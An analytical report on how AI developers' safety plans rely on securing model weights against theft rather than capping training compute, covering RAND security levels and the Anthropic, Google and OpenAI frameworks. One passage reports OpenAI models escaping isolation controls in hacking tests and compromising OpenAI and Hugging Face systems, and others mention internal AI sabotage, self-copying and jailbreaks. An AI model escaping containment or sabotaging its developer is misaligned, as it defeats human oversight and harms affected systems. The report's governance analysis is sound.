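# Protecting model weights instead of capping training compute in AI developers' safety plans

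## Model weights, training compute and the ways an AI model can spread

Several AI developers, and people who work for them, have published plans for reaching very powerful AI safely. One aim is non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more actors. To achieve this, the plans rely mainly on protecting trained models from theft, with help from governments, and do not cap the computing power used in training. A cap would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, however well the developer could protect it. The plans rarely argue explicitly for protecting models over capping compute, so readers have to infer much of the reasoning. The choice arises because copying a trained model costs a tiny fraction of what training it does.

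### Weights and the cost of training

A large language model is mostly a long list of numbers, which are arbitrary before training. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next token (a fragment of about three quarters of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. It does this for trillions of tokens. The final numbers are the model weights. A much shorter specification, the architecture, describes how to combine the weights with an input to get an output.

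Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), which explains how to run the model, gives their format as four bits each. At that size, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, which a portable hard drive could hold.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into producing the weights. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token of training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For an earlier Moonshot model, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) supplies the figures. K2 has a trillion weights, but its design switches on only 32 billion of them for any one token, and the main phase of training ran through 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

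6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

without the further training that came afterwards.

Running the finished model doesn't involve correcting its weights, so it takes about two operations per active weight per token, or 64 billion FLOP per token for K2. This fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that a token takes around three times as much compute in training as in use. By these estimates, training K2 took as much compute as generating 46.5 trillion tokens. Generating that many in a single stream, at 100 tokens a second, would take nearly 15,000 years.

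That comparison is with one stream of text. A company with many customers runs many streams at once, and can spend about as much on running models as on training them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, roughly calculated that this was true of OpenAI at a time when its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day.

### What a thief saves and what a thief still needs

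Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also benefits from the data and unpublished methods that went into the weights. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights file, and chips to run the model on. A thief who has both can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

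The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do. For one copy of Kimi K3, vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, a single server that barely holds the model, or at least sixteen of Nvidia's B200 chips. A fairly small organisation could rent that many. Matching the developer's own use of the model would take far more. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can then run millions of copies of it at the same time. Unlike the developer, a thief may not have that many chips.

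This matters more as developers get better results by letting models compute for longer on each answer. Ord points out that if every answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and stealing the weights saves the thief a smaller share of the total cost. He makes an exception for people who want only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, because they can afford heavy computation on each one. A shortage of chips therefore limits a state that wants millions of AI workers much more than a terrorist group that wants advice from a single copy.

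### Five routes to a second actor

A capability that one developer has built can reach someone else in five ways.

- Theft of weights. An outsider or an employee copies the file, and the model works for its new holder as soon as there are chips to run it.
- Independent training. Another developer gathers its own chips, data and staff and trains a comparable model, taking nothing from the first.
- Leaked methods. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same compute, get out through a document, a departing employee or a conversation. The recipient gets no model but can use the knowledge in every model it trains from then on.
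- Distillation. Another developer trains its own model on the outputs of the stronger one, which it may be able to collect as an ordinary customer.
- Open release. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did when it put out Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. After that, as RAND observes, nobody gains anything by guarding particular copies.

Weight security acts most directly on the first of these. It covers all the measures that protect weights, and the computing clusters that hold them, from theft and tampering. RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. First, weights bring together everything that is hard to get in AI development, so losing them does the most harm. Second, they are easier to guard than the other ingredients. The file is huge, which makes copying it slower and easier to notice, and most staff can work through an interface that never lets them read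 the whole file. An architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it and many engineers need to know it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen methods. Weights give an adversary a working model immediately. Methods can be worth more over several generations of models, but only to an adversary with the compute, data and engineers to use them.

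### Caps, thresholds, export controls and security duties

Four kinds of rule bear on these routes, and people often confuse them, partly because two of them include a FLOP figure. A hypothetical developer, Corvane, can buy advanced chips in its own country and plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under a compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, Corvane may not carry out the training, even if its security is excellent and its test results are reassuring. It may train a smaller model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap by itself does not stop it from publishing that model's weights or leaving them on an unlocked laptop.

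A developer that crosses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can continue training but takes on duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting the results to a government. Corvane could use a thousand times as much compute as long as it fulfilled those duties. All the compute thresholds that Ord finds in legislation work this way. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. An executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California uses compute and revenue together to determine which firms must make disclosures to the state.

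An export control on chips bars sellers from shipping advanced chips to certain countries or buyers. Corvane buys its chips domestically, so the control does not limit its training run. A competitor in a listed country cannot lawfully buy the chips to train a rival model, and a thief there would have trouble running a stolen copy at scale. But the control does not cover weights, so unless another rule forbids it, Corvane can post its model online and the competitor can download it.

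Under a rule that requires developers to secure model weights, Corvane could train a model of any size but would have to protect its weights. It would break the rule by storing them carelessly or by giving hundreds of employees access they do not need. Corvane might still be allowed to publish the weights deliberately, depending on how the rule is written, because a rule against theft does not necessarily prohibit publication.

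Real proposals combine weight protection with training-compute thresholds. Anthropic (2026), in a framework written mainly for the US federal government, would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those developers would have to run a security programme for their weights and training infrastructure, among other things. The FLOP threshold helps determine which developers are covered, but the obligations don't include a cap on training compute.

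Caps and thresholds both rely on training compute, which Epoch AI rightly calls a useful proxy for capability, but which can miss capable models. Kimi K2's main training run, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Computation at the time of use also adds capability that training compute doesn't measure. In an earlier version of his paper *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord suggested that each tenfold increase in computation per answer is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the main phase of training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 factors of ten, making it roughly as capable as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord acknowledged that many techniques at the time stopped helping well before that point, but he expected developers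 to raise the limit.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system "secure" or "protected" means little without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should stop. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them, and each budget is for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
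|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
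| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, but the assurance weakens towards the top. A system at SL4 should "likely" defeat most attacks of its class, while for SL5 RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but they reserve SL5-class operations for a few targets. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5.

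A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale to training methods, give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are another scale, with confusingly similar numbers. An ASL is based on how much harm a model could do, and sets the precautions it warrants against both theft and misuse by customers. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expected the first AI able to replace people in any remote job to need ASL-4 precautions, and broadly superhuman AI to need ASL-5. He described the ASL-3 security standard as no great departure from good industry practice, and the ASL-4 standard as defence against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. His description of the ASL-4 standard comes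 close to RAND's SL4. However, a company that places a model at ASL-3 is judging how dangerous the model is and naming the standard it means to apply, whereas a company that claims SL3 is predicting that ten professional hackers with several months and a million dollars would probably fail to steal the model.

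## What AI developers' plans say about theft and about limits on training

RAND's security levels and Anthropic's safety levels both appear in developers' published plans, usually next to a promise about what a company will do before it trains or releases a stronger model. The most informal of these plans, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024), lists what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to do for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman wrote it as a personal view and warned that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

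### Staying near the frontier behind strong security

Bowman divides the work into three chapters, according to what the developer's best models can do. In Chapter 1, where he placed Anthropic at the time, the models cannot yet replace people in every remote job. He expected most of the work to happen in this chapter. In Chapter 2 they can, and they speed up AI research, including safety research. By Chapter 3 they are broadly superhuman. Bowman gives the developer no tasks for Chapter 3. He thinks a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error, and one that has solved them should help hand the big decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

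Because a thief could switch off the safeguards, Bowman wants the developer to meet the ASL-3 security standard in Chapter 1, then ASL-4, and to be able to show outsiders that it has. He estimates that ASL-4 is about as much security as Anthropic could put in place without heavily disrupting its research and products. Even so, Chapter 2 requires more security, enough to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. By then, Bowman expects the weights to be among the most sought-after resources in history. The first commenter on the post thought this protection would come too late. Meeting the ASL-5 standard would probably require air gaps, which physically cut a network off from all others, and further measures that would make it much harder for most researchers to do their jobs. Bowman also wants developers to protect algorithmic secrets, which he thinks could be even harder.

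So he would accept a great deal of disruption for security, but he proposes nothing similar to limit the size of training runs. The checklist mentions compute as something a developer might fail to get enough of. Staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority of Chapter 1, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding, because a developer needs frontier models to do useful safety research. A company that does this safely also weakens the excuse that safety is commercially impractical.

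Bowman wants the developer to prepare for a pause. If making these systems safe turns out to be extremely hard, the company must be able to stop developing and releasing new frontier models, with no guarantee of when it could start again. He admits that this could put the company's survival at risk, and he thinks planning ahead might decide whether it recovers. A lack of adequate safeguards would trigger the pause, regardless of how much compute the models take.

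In Bowman's checklist, governments might judge whether a developer's evidence of safety is good enough, would work with developers to make society harder to attack, and by Chapter 3 would probably have taken over many decisions from the company. Bowman doesn't ask them to help guard weights, even at ASL-5, and he never mentions compute caps. Neither omission is strong evidence of his views, because he warns that the list leans heavily towards technical research and he may have left the policy questions to other people.

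### Security as the condition for further training

The pause that Bowman had in mind came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook on catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under the policy's if-then rules, the company had to adopt stricter protections if a model had a certain dangerous ability, or if tests couldn't rule that out.

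Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set a deployment standard, which covered misuse of the model by customers and staff, and a security standard, which covered theft and tampering. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon had to meet both standards at ASL-3. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals.

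ASL-3 security had to protect against theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It had to protect against states only if they used broad techniques that didn't target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected even this level of security to take the work of 5 to 10% of its employees. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, and thought it might need something stronger.

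Anthropic also planned for a model needing ASL-3 security before the company had it. It would first look for a stopgap that gave equal protection, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. Until it had ASL-3 security, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability, and it would pause any training run that reached that level.

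In a footnote to this rule, Anthropic considered ASL-3 security sufficient to end the pause and continue training, even if the company hadn't met the deployment standard. It could therefore keep improving a model that it couldn't yet release safely, as long as the weights were secure enough. This passage comes closer than any other in these plans to stating that weight security could take the place of a compute cap. But Anthropic was comparing security with deployment safeguards, and it didn't mention caps or explain its choice.

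The same policy did contain a compute limit of a sort. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra FLOP, so a method that gives the same performance for half the computation doubles effective compute. A fourfold increase in effective compute was one of the triggers for full testing. Suppose that Corvane, the hypothetical developer, had adopted the policy and had trained its last tested model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A successor trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods twice as efficient, would have 2 × 2 = 4 times the effective compute and would need the full tests.

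If the tests had put the earlier model only just below a danger threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit the next run to a smaller increase, say a factor of two, until ASL-3 measures were in place. Corvane's better methods alone would account for that doubling, leaving no room for extra FLOP. This is a ceiling on training, but the company sets it at its own discretion and lifts it once the safeguards are ready.

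Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, has a rule similar to Anthropic's. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it inside the company or developing it further. Google requires security for the weights before further development as well as before release. For models that speed up AI research, it adds safeguards on high-risk uses inside the company, but does not require them for further development.

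Google's framework allows further development when security is good and doesn't reliably prevent it when security is poor. Google recommends a security level for each capability level, but it can accept a lower one if its protection matches what other companies give similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For example, if a competitor guarded a comparable model at SL2, Google could continue development at SL2 while recommending SL3 to everyone.

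### How Anthropic's promise became a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company had put ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and Anthropic (2026) credits that policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. But Anthropic also gave three reasons to doubt that the approach would work at higher levels.

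Tests had been less decisive than the company had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to put the strictest protections in place alone.

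Anthropic illustrated this last difficulty with weight security, quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community." This creates a problem under the old rule that Anthropic doesn't spell out. If a company may not train a certain kind of model until it reaches a certain level of security, and it can't reach that level without help, its promise to secure the model also commits it to stop. It can then wait for help, stop, or change the rule. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so that it could meet them easily, decided that this would undermine the policy, and changed the rule.

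Since then the policy has had two parts. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, explains this split. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

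That argument against one developer stopping alone is much weaker when applied to a cap that binds every developer, because nobody could then lawfully get ahead of those who complied. Anthropic doesn't discuss such a cap.

Under the new policy, inadequate security no longer stops training automatically. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's protections are adequate. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy updates page in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It still promises to delay its work if it is clearly in the lead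 and cannot show that it has contained the risks.

Outside opinion on the rewrite was mixed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the announcement, an Anthropic employee expected some people to be upset at the loss of hard commitments. The employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. The promise to pause therefore always had an exception that depended on competitors, and version 3.0 made that dependence much easier to see.

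### Security near SL4, and against whom

In the industry-wide part of version 3.4, Anthropic recommends stronger security for more capable models. For models that help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models at two higher thresholds, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

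The first threshold is a model that could take the place of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a novel weapon of this kind. The second is AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. For now, the field to watch is AI itself. Anthropic will consider this second threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic imagines a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

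The company promises less for itself than it recommends to the industry. For novel weapons, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to fund "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious projects meant to find unusual ways to hold off the best-resourced attackers. It had started these projects by April 2026. Neither commitment requires the company to reach SL4 by the time a model needs it.

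At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft, even by groups backed by top-tier states, won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It suggests that this would probably take security near SL4. But an AI that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a leading state's top-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop. A developer could therefore follow the security advice and still be unable to make the argument.

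Anthropic also says a developer should protect its weights against the strongest plausible attacker that is not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

Suppose only two rival states, each home to a leading developer, can get past SL3. Without an agreement between the states, both developers need something like SL4. If both states join a regime that enforces the same precautions on everyone, and each can check that the other complies, the strongest attacker outside the regime may be a criminal syndicate, and SL3 might be enough.

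Anthropic doesn't explain this clause, but the reasoning is probably that much of the danger in theft comes from the thief's freedom to run the model without safeguards. A thief who had to keep the same safeguards would gain an advantage over competitors but would add less to the risk of catastrophe. The word "credible" makes the clause hard to satisfy, because members of the regime would have to trust that a rival wasn't secretly running a stolen copy without the safeguards. A single copy can fit on one server, which would be harder for inspectors to find than a large training run.

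Anthropic sketches a form of oversight in which outside bodies would decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether each analysis is good enough. National regulators might eventually do this, with countries harmonising their standards, and auditors could begin sooner on a voluntary basis. The sketch neither requires nor excludes a compute cap. The clause also means that Anthropic treats governance and security as partial substitutes, with each developer needing less security the more actors a regime binds.

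Google also recommends SL4 for the same kind of AI, a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers at about the same cost. It reasons that a thief with enough compute could use such a model to reach much stronger capabilities quickly. The table gives Google's recommendations in full. "SL2+" is Google's own term for SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

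| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reason for not asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources towards severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be expert thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
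| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | The gain would come from whole systems and ways of working more than from the weights |
| Fully automate teams of AI researchers | SL4 | None; Google accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

For most of these capabilities, Google does not aim to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. It admits that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it doesn't think the extra security would justify the lost innovation.

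Google also insists that the whole field must adopt SL4 together, or its recommendations will be of little use to society. Suppose that five developers have equally capable models, and four reach SL4 while the fifth stays at SL2. A criminal syndicate, which SL2 isn't meant to stop, would steal from the fifth, and the world would be little safer despite the money the other four had spent. But the same reasoning can excuse weak protection, because each developer can point to the others' failings. Google has this excuse because it allows itself to match other companies' security.

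### What Anthropic wants governments to require

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposes making these voluntary measures legal requirements. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP helps determine which developers are covered but does not cap training compute. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capability might then make more sense.

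These developers would have to run a security programme that protects against insiders as well as outsiders. Anthropic doesn't specify a RAND security level but asks for protection in proportion to the consequences of a breach, so a regulator would have to decide whether a given model needed SL3, SL4 or something else. Developers would also have to report a theft of weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it, and outside evaluators with privileged access to a model would need matching security.

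The proposed government help with guarding weights is modest. Developers would regularly hire or assemble teams to attack their own defences, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness they had found and how far they had got in fixing them. Government agencies might later try running such tests, alone or with developers. Anthropic also wants a government unit, working with the intelligence agencies, to track who is misusing AI for cyberattacks or distilling models that have advanced hacking skills. It does not ask the state to build or defend secure clusters, although it had recently quoted RAND on the need for the national security community's help at SL5.

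The penalties are tougher, but they take effect late. If a developer skipped the required evaluations, or if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards, the agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to existing models. Anthropic offers these as options for debate and suggests limits on the agency's discretion, such as requiring it to go to court.

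If Corvane had broken these rules, it might have lost the right to release its next model. But none of the listed remedies would have stopped it from training that model, and the copy on its servers could still have been stolen. A government that wanted to intervene before the dangerous weights existed would need another power, such as the power to cap training compute. Anthropic neither proposes such a cap nor argues against one.

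### OpenAI's rules for critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bases its rules on capability, with two thresholds, High and Critical. The company will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. This appears stricter than Google's rule, which lets development continue if the weights are secure. OpenAI's preparations include protection against intruders. When its models neared the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI outlined plans for additional security controls and wider testing.

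The Critical threshold became a practical matter in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

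OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and learns from the resulting rewards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the pause would last while the company strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

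OpenAI did hold back a training run, to its own disadvantage, but the pause covered only one run at one company, and OpenAI was more worried about a model escaping than about someone stealing it. Some security measures help with both problems. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, which should also hinder intruders, and Google observes that its own security measures protect against a model copying itself to outside systems.

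In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, which applies parts of the company's approach to the laws of California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of that approach. The new document covers security risk management in its own chapter, separate from measures against misuse and loss of control. OpenAI also wants governments to require AI developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control, and it has promised separate proposals on pacing frontier development. These issues are pressing for OpenAI because the first of its three main goals includes an automated AI researcher, according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic and Google both recommend security near SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research.

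### Explicit choices and silence about caps

Bowman, Anthropic and Google do not explicitly choose security over caps in these plans, because none of them mentions caps and explains why it preferred security. Two of the documents do include a narrower rule that lets training continue without other safeguards as long as the weights are secure. The last column of the table records this rule separately from silence about caps.

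| Plan | Weight security | Role of government | What can hold up training | Choice or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, *The Checklist*, 2024 | ASL-4, then ASL-5 | May judge evidence of safety; no request for help with guarding weights | A lack of adequate safeguards | Silence about caps |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2, 2025 | ASL-3; at least ASL-4 for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Anthropic shares its findings with policymakers | Missing security; at the company's discretion, a temporary limit on effective compute | Explicit choice of security as enough to continue training at ASL-3; silence about caps on the industry |
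| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, 2026 | Near SL4 for the industry at two thresholds; at least ASL-3 for Anthropic | Outside oversight, possibly through national regulation | The company's own judgement, and its promise to delay in certain cases | Explicit argument against pausing alone; silence about caps |
| Anthropic, Advanced AI Framework, 2026 | A legal duty with no fixed level | Receives reports, seeks penalties, may help to test defences | No remedy aimed at training | Silence about caps, although a FLOP figure helps to decide who is covered |
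| Google, framework version 3.1, 2026 | SL2+ to SL4, depending on capability | Receives information about serious unmitigated risks | Missing security, with exceptions | Explicit choice of security as enough to continue development; silence about caps |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, under revision in August 2026 | Extra controls as models near a threshold | In separate proposals, requires developers, hosts and users to secure their systems | Missing safeguards at the Critical threshold | Limits depend on capability; proposals on pace still to come |

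## The argument for protecting weights instead of capping compute

None of these plans sets out a case against compute caps, so the seven-premise argument below is a reconstruction. Most of the premises have some support in what the companies and their staff have written, but no company has published them together as one argument.

1. Much of the danger from a very capable model lies in other people holding it.
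2. Theft is the quickest way for them to get it.
3. The developer can stop theft before the model is dangerous enough for theft to be a catastrophe.
4. Governments will help with the protection that a company can't manage alone.
5. Few others can train an equal model soon.
6. Training methods spread slowly.
7. The developer uses the lead it gains to make its own models safe.

If all seven are true, protecting the weights keeps a dangerous capability with one careful developer for a useful length of time, and that developer can continue training larger models. A cap would stop some of that training and add little protection against proliferation. In this report, "the substitution" means relying on weight security instead of a cap to prevent proliferation.

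### Who would hold the model, and how they would get it

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest statement of the first premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He worries about small groups with biological weapons, but more about states. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and they had nothing like it. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, but he also lists democratic governments, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. Weight security does nothing about a developer that misuses its own model, and little about a model that pursues harmful goals on the developer's own servers. The more of the total risk someone assigns to those two cases, the less the other six premises can support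 the argument.

Anthropic's policy contains evidence against the second premise. In May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained in the policy's changelog that the biological threat it had in mind was a large number of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do this through a universal jailbreak (a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. For models that could automate entry-level AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

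The second premise is more plausible for states. Someone with a jailbreak still gets answers from the developer's servers, only as fast as the developer allows, and the developer may notice. A government that wants to run millions of copies in secret, or to alter the model, needs the weights. So the premise may hold for the attackers who are hardest to stop but not for the easiest. That would weaken the argument, because moderate security would protect mostly against people for whom a jailbreak is quicker than theft.

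### Stopping theft in time

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of its policy, doubts the third premise. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, he reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would need protection against state-backed programmes within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in that time except to pause development, possibly for years, or to prioritise security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by releasing models only in very limited settings.

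If Karnofsky is right, protecting weights instead of capping compute loses most of its appeal. People prefer weight security to a cap largely because it lets training continue. A developer that has to pause training to build the security loses that advantage, and one that continues without it has neither secure weights nor a cap on compute.

Karnofsky also questions whether protecting weights is the best focus for a security team. Anthropic had put much of its security effort into limiting how much data could leave its network, which makes it harder to copy out a file as large as a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

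The fourth premise matters mainly because it could make up for weaknesses in the third. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models needed the strictest protections, the world would see the danger and governments would help. By February 2026, it was describing government engagement on safety as a long-term project that wasn't happening by itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on Bowman's checklist and wanted protection against states sooner, is less sure that a developer needs the government for this. It could hire people who used to do such work for governments, and air-gapping a cluster is simple in concept. But a model on an air-gapped cluster can't serve the public over the internet. A company might therefore be able to protect its weights without government help, but it would lose much of its business while its competitors kept selling.

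### Close rivals and short recipes

Anthropic's leaders come close to contradicting the fifth premise. Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. Both men offer the closeness of rivals as a reason not to stop, but it is just as good a reason to expect little from weight security. If Corvane's competitors can train an equal of its model within six months, even perfect security delays the spread of the capability by only six months.

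The fifth premise might mean only that few developers outside the reach of the same laws can soon train an equally capable model, which would avoid the contradiction. Amodei distinguishes companies in democratic countries, which a common legal framework could bind, from autocracies, which he wants to deprive of chips. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. This narrower premise is easier to believe, but it makes the argument depend on export controls and domestic regulation as well as on security, and Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals of both kinds.

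The sixth premise supports the fifth, because a follower with good methods needs less compute. Bowman explains that methods are hard to keep secret because a valuable finding can often fit into a few sentences, and employees who leave will remember it. Amodei calls the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple"; if he is right, there is less to keep secret. If methods spread quickly, a developer may guard its weights successfully and still lose its lead.

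### Using the lead

The steps described so far gain time, which is only useful if someone uses it. Amodei wants democratic countries to "spend" some of their advantage over autocracies on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. He doesn't say how much of the advantage they should use this way.

Anthropic's promise to delay its work when it is in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, and the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If rivals were close behind, Anthropic could keep this promise without ever slowing down, so the seventh premise depends on the fifth. Anthropic separately promises that if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe, it will match their precautions and delay if it has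 to. A single competitor with one better safeguard would not require a delay.

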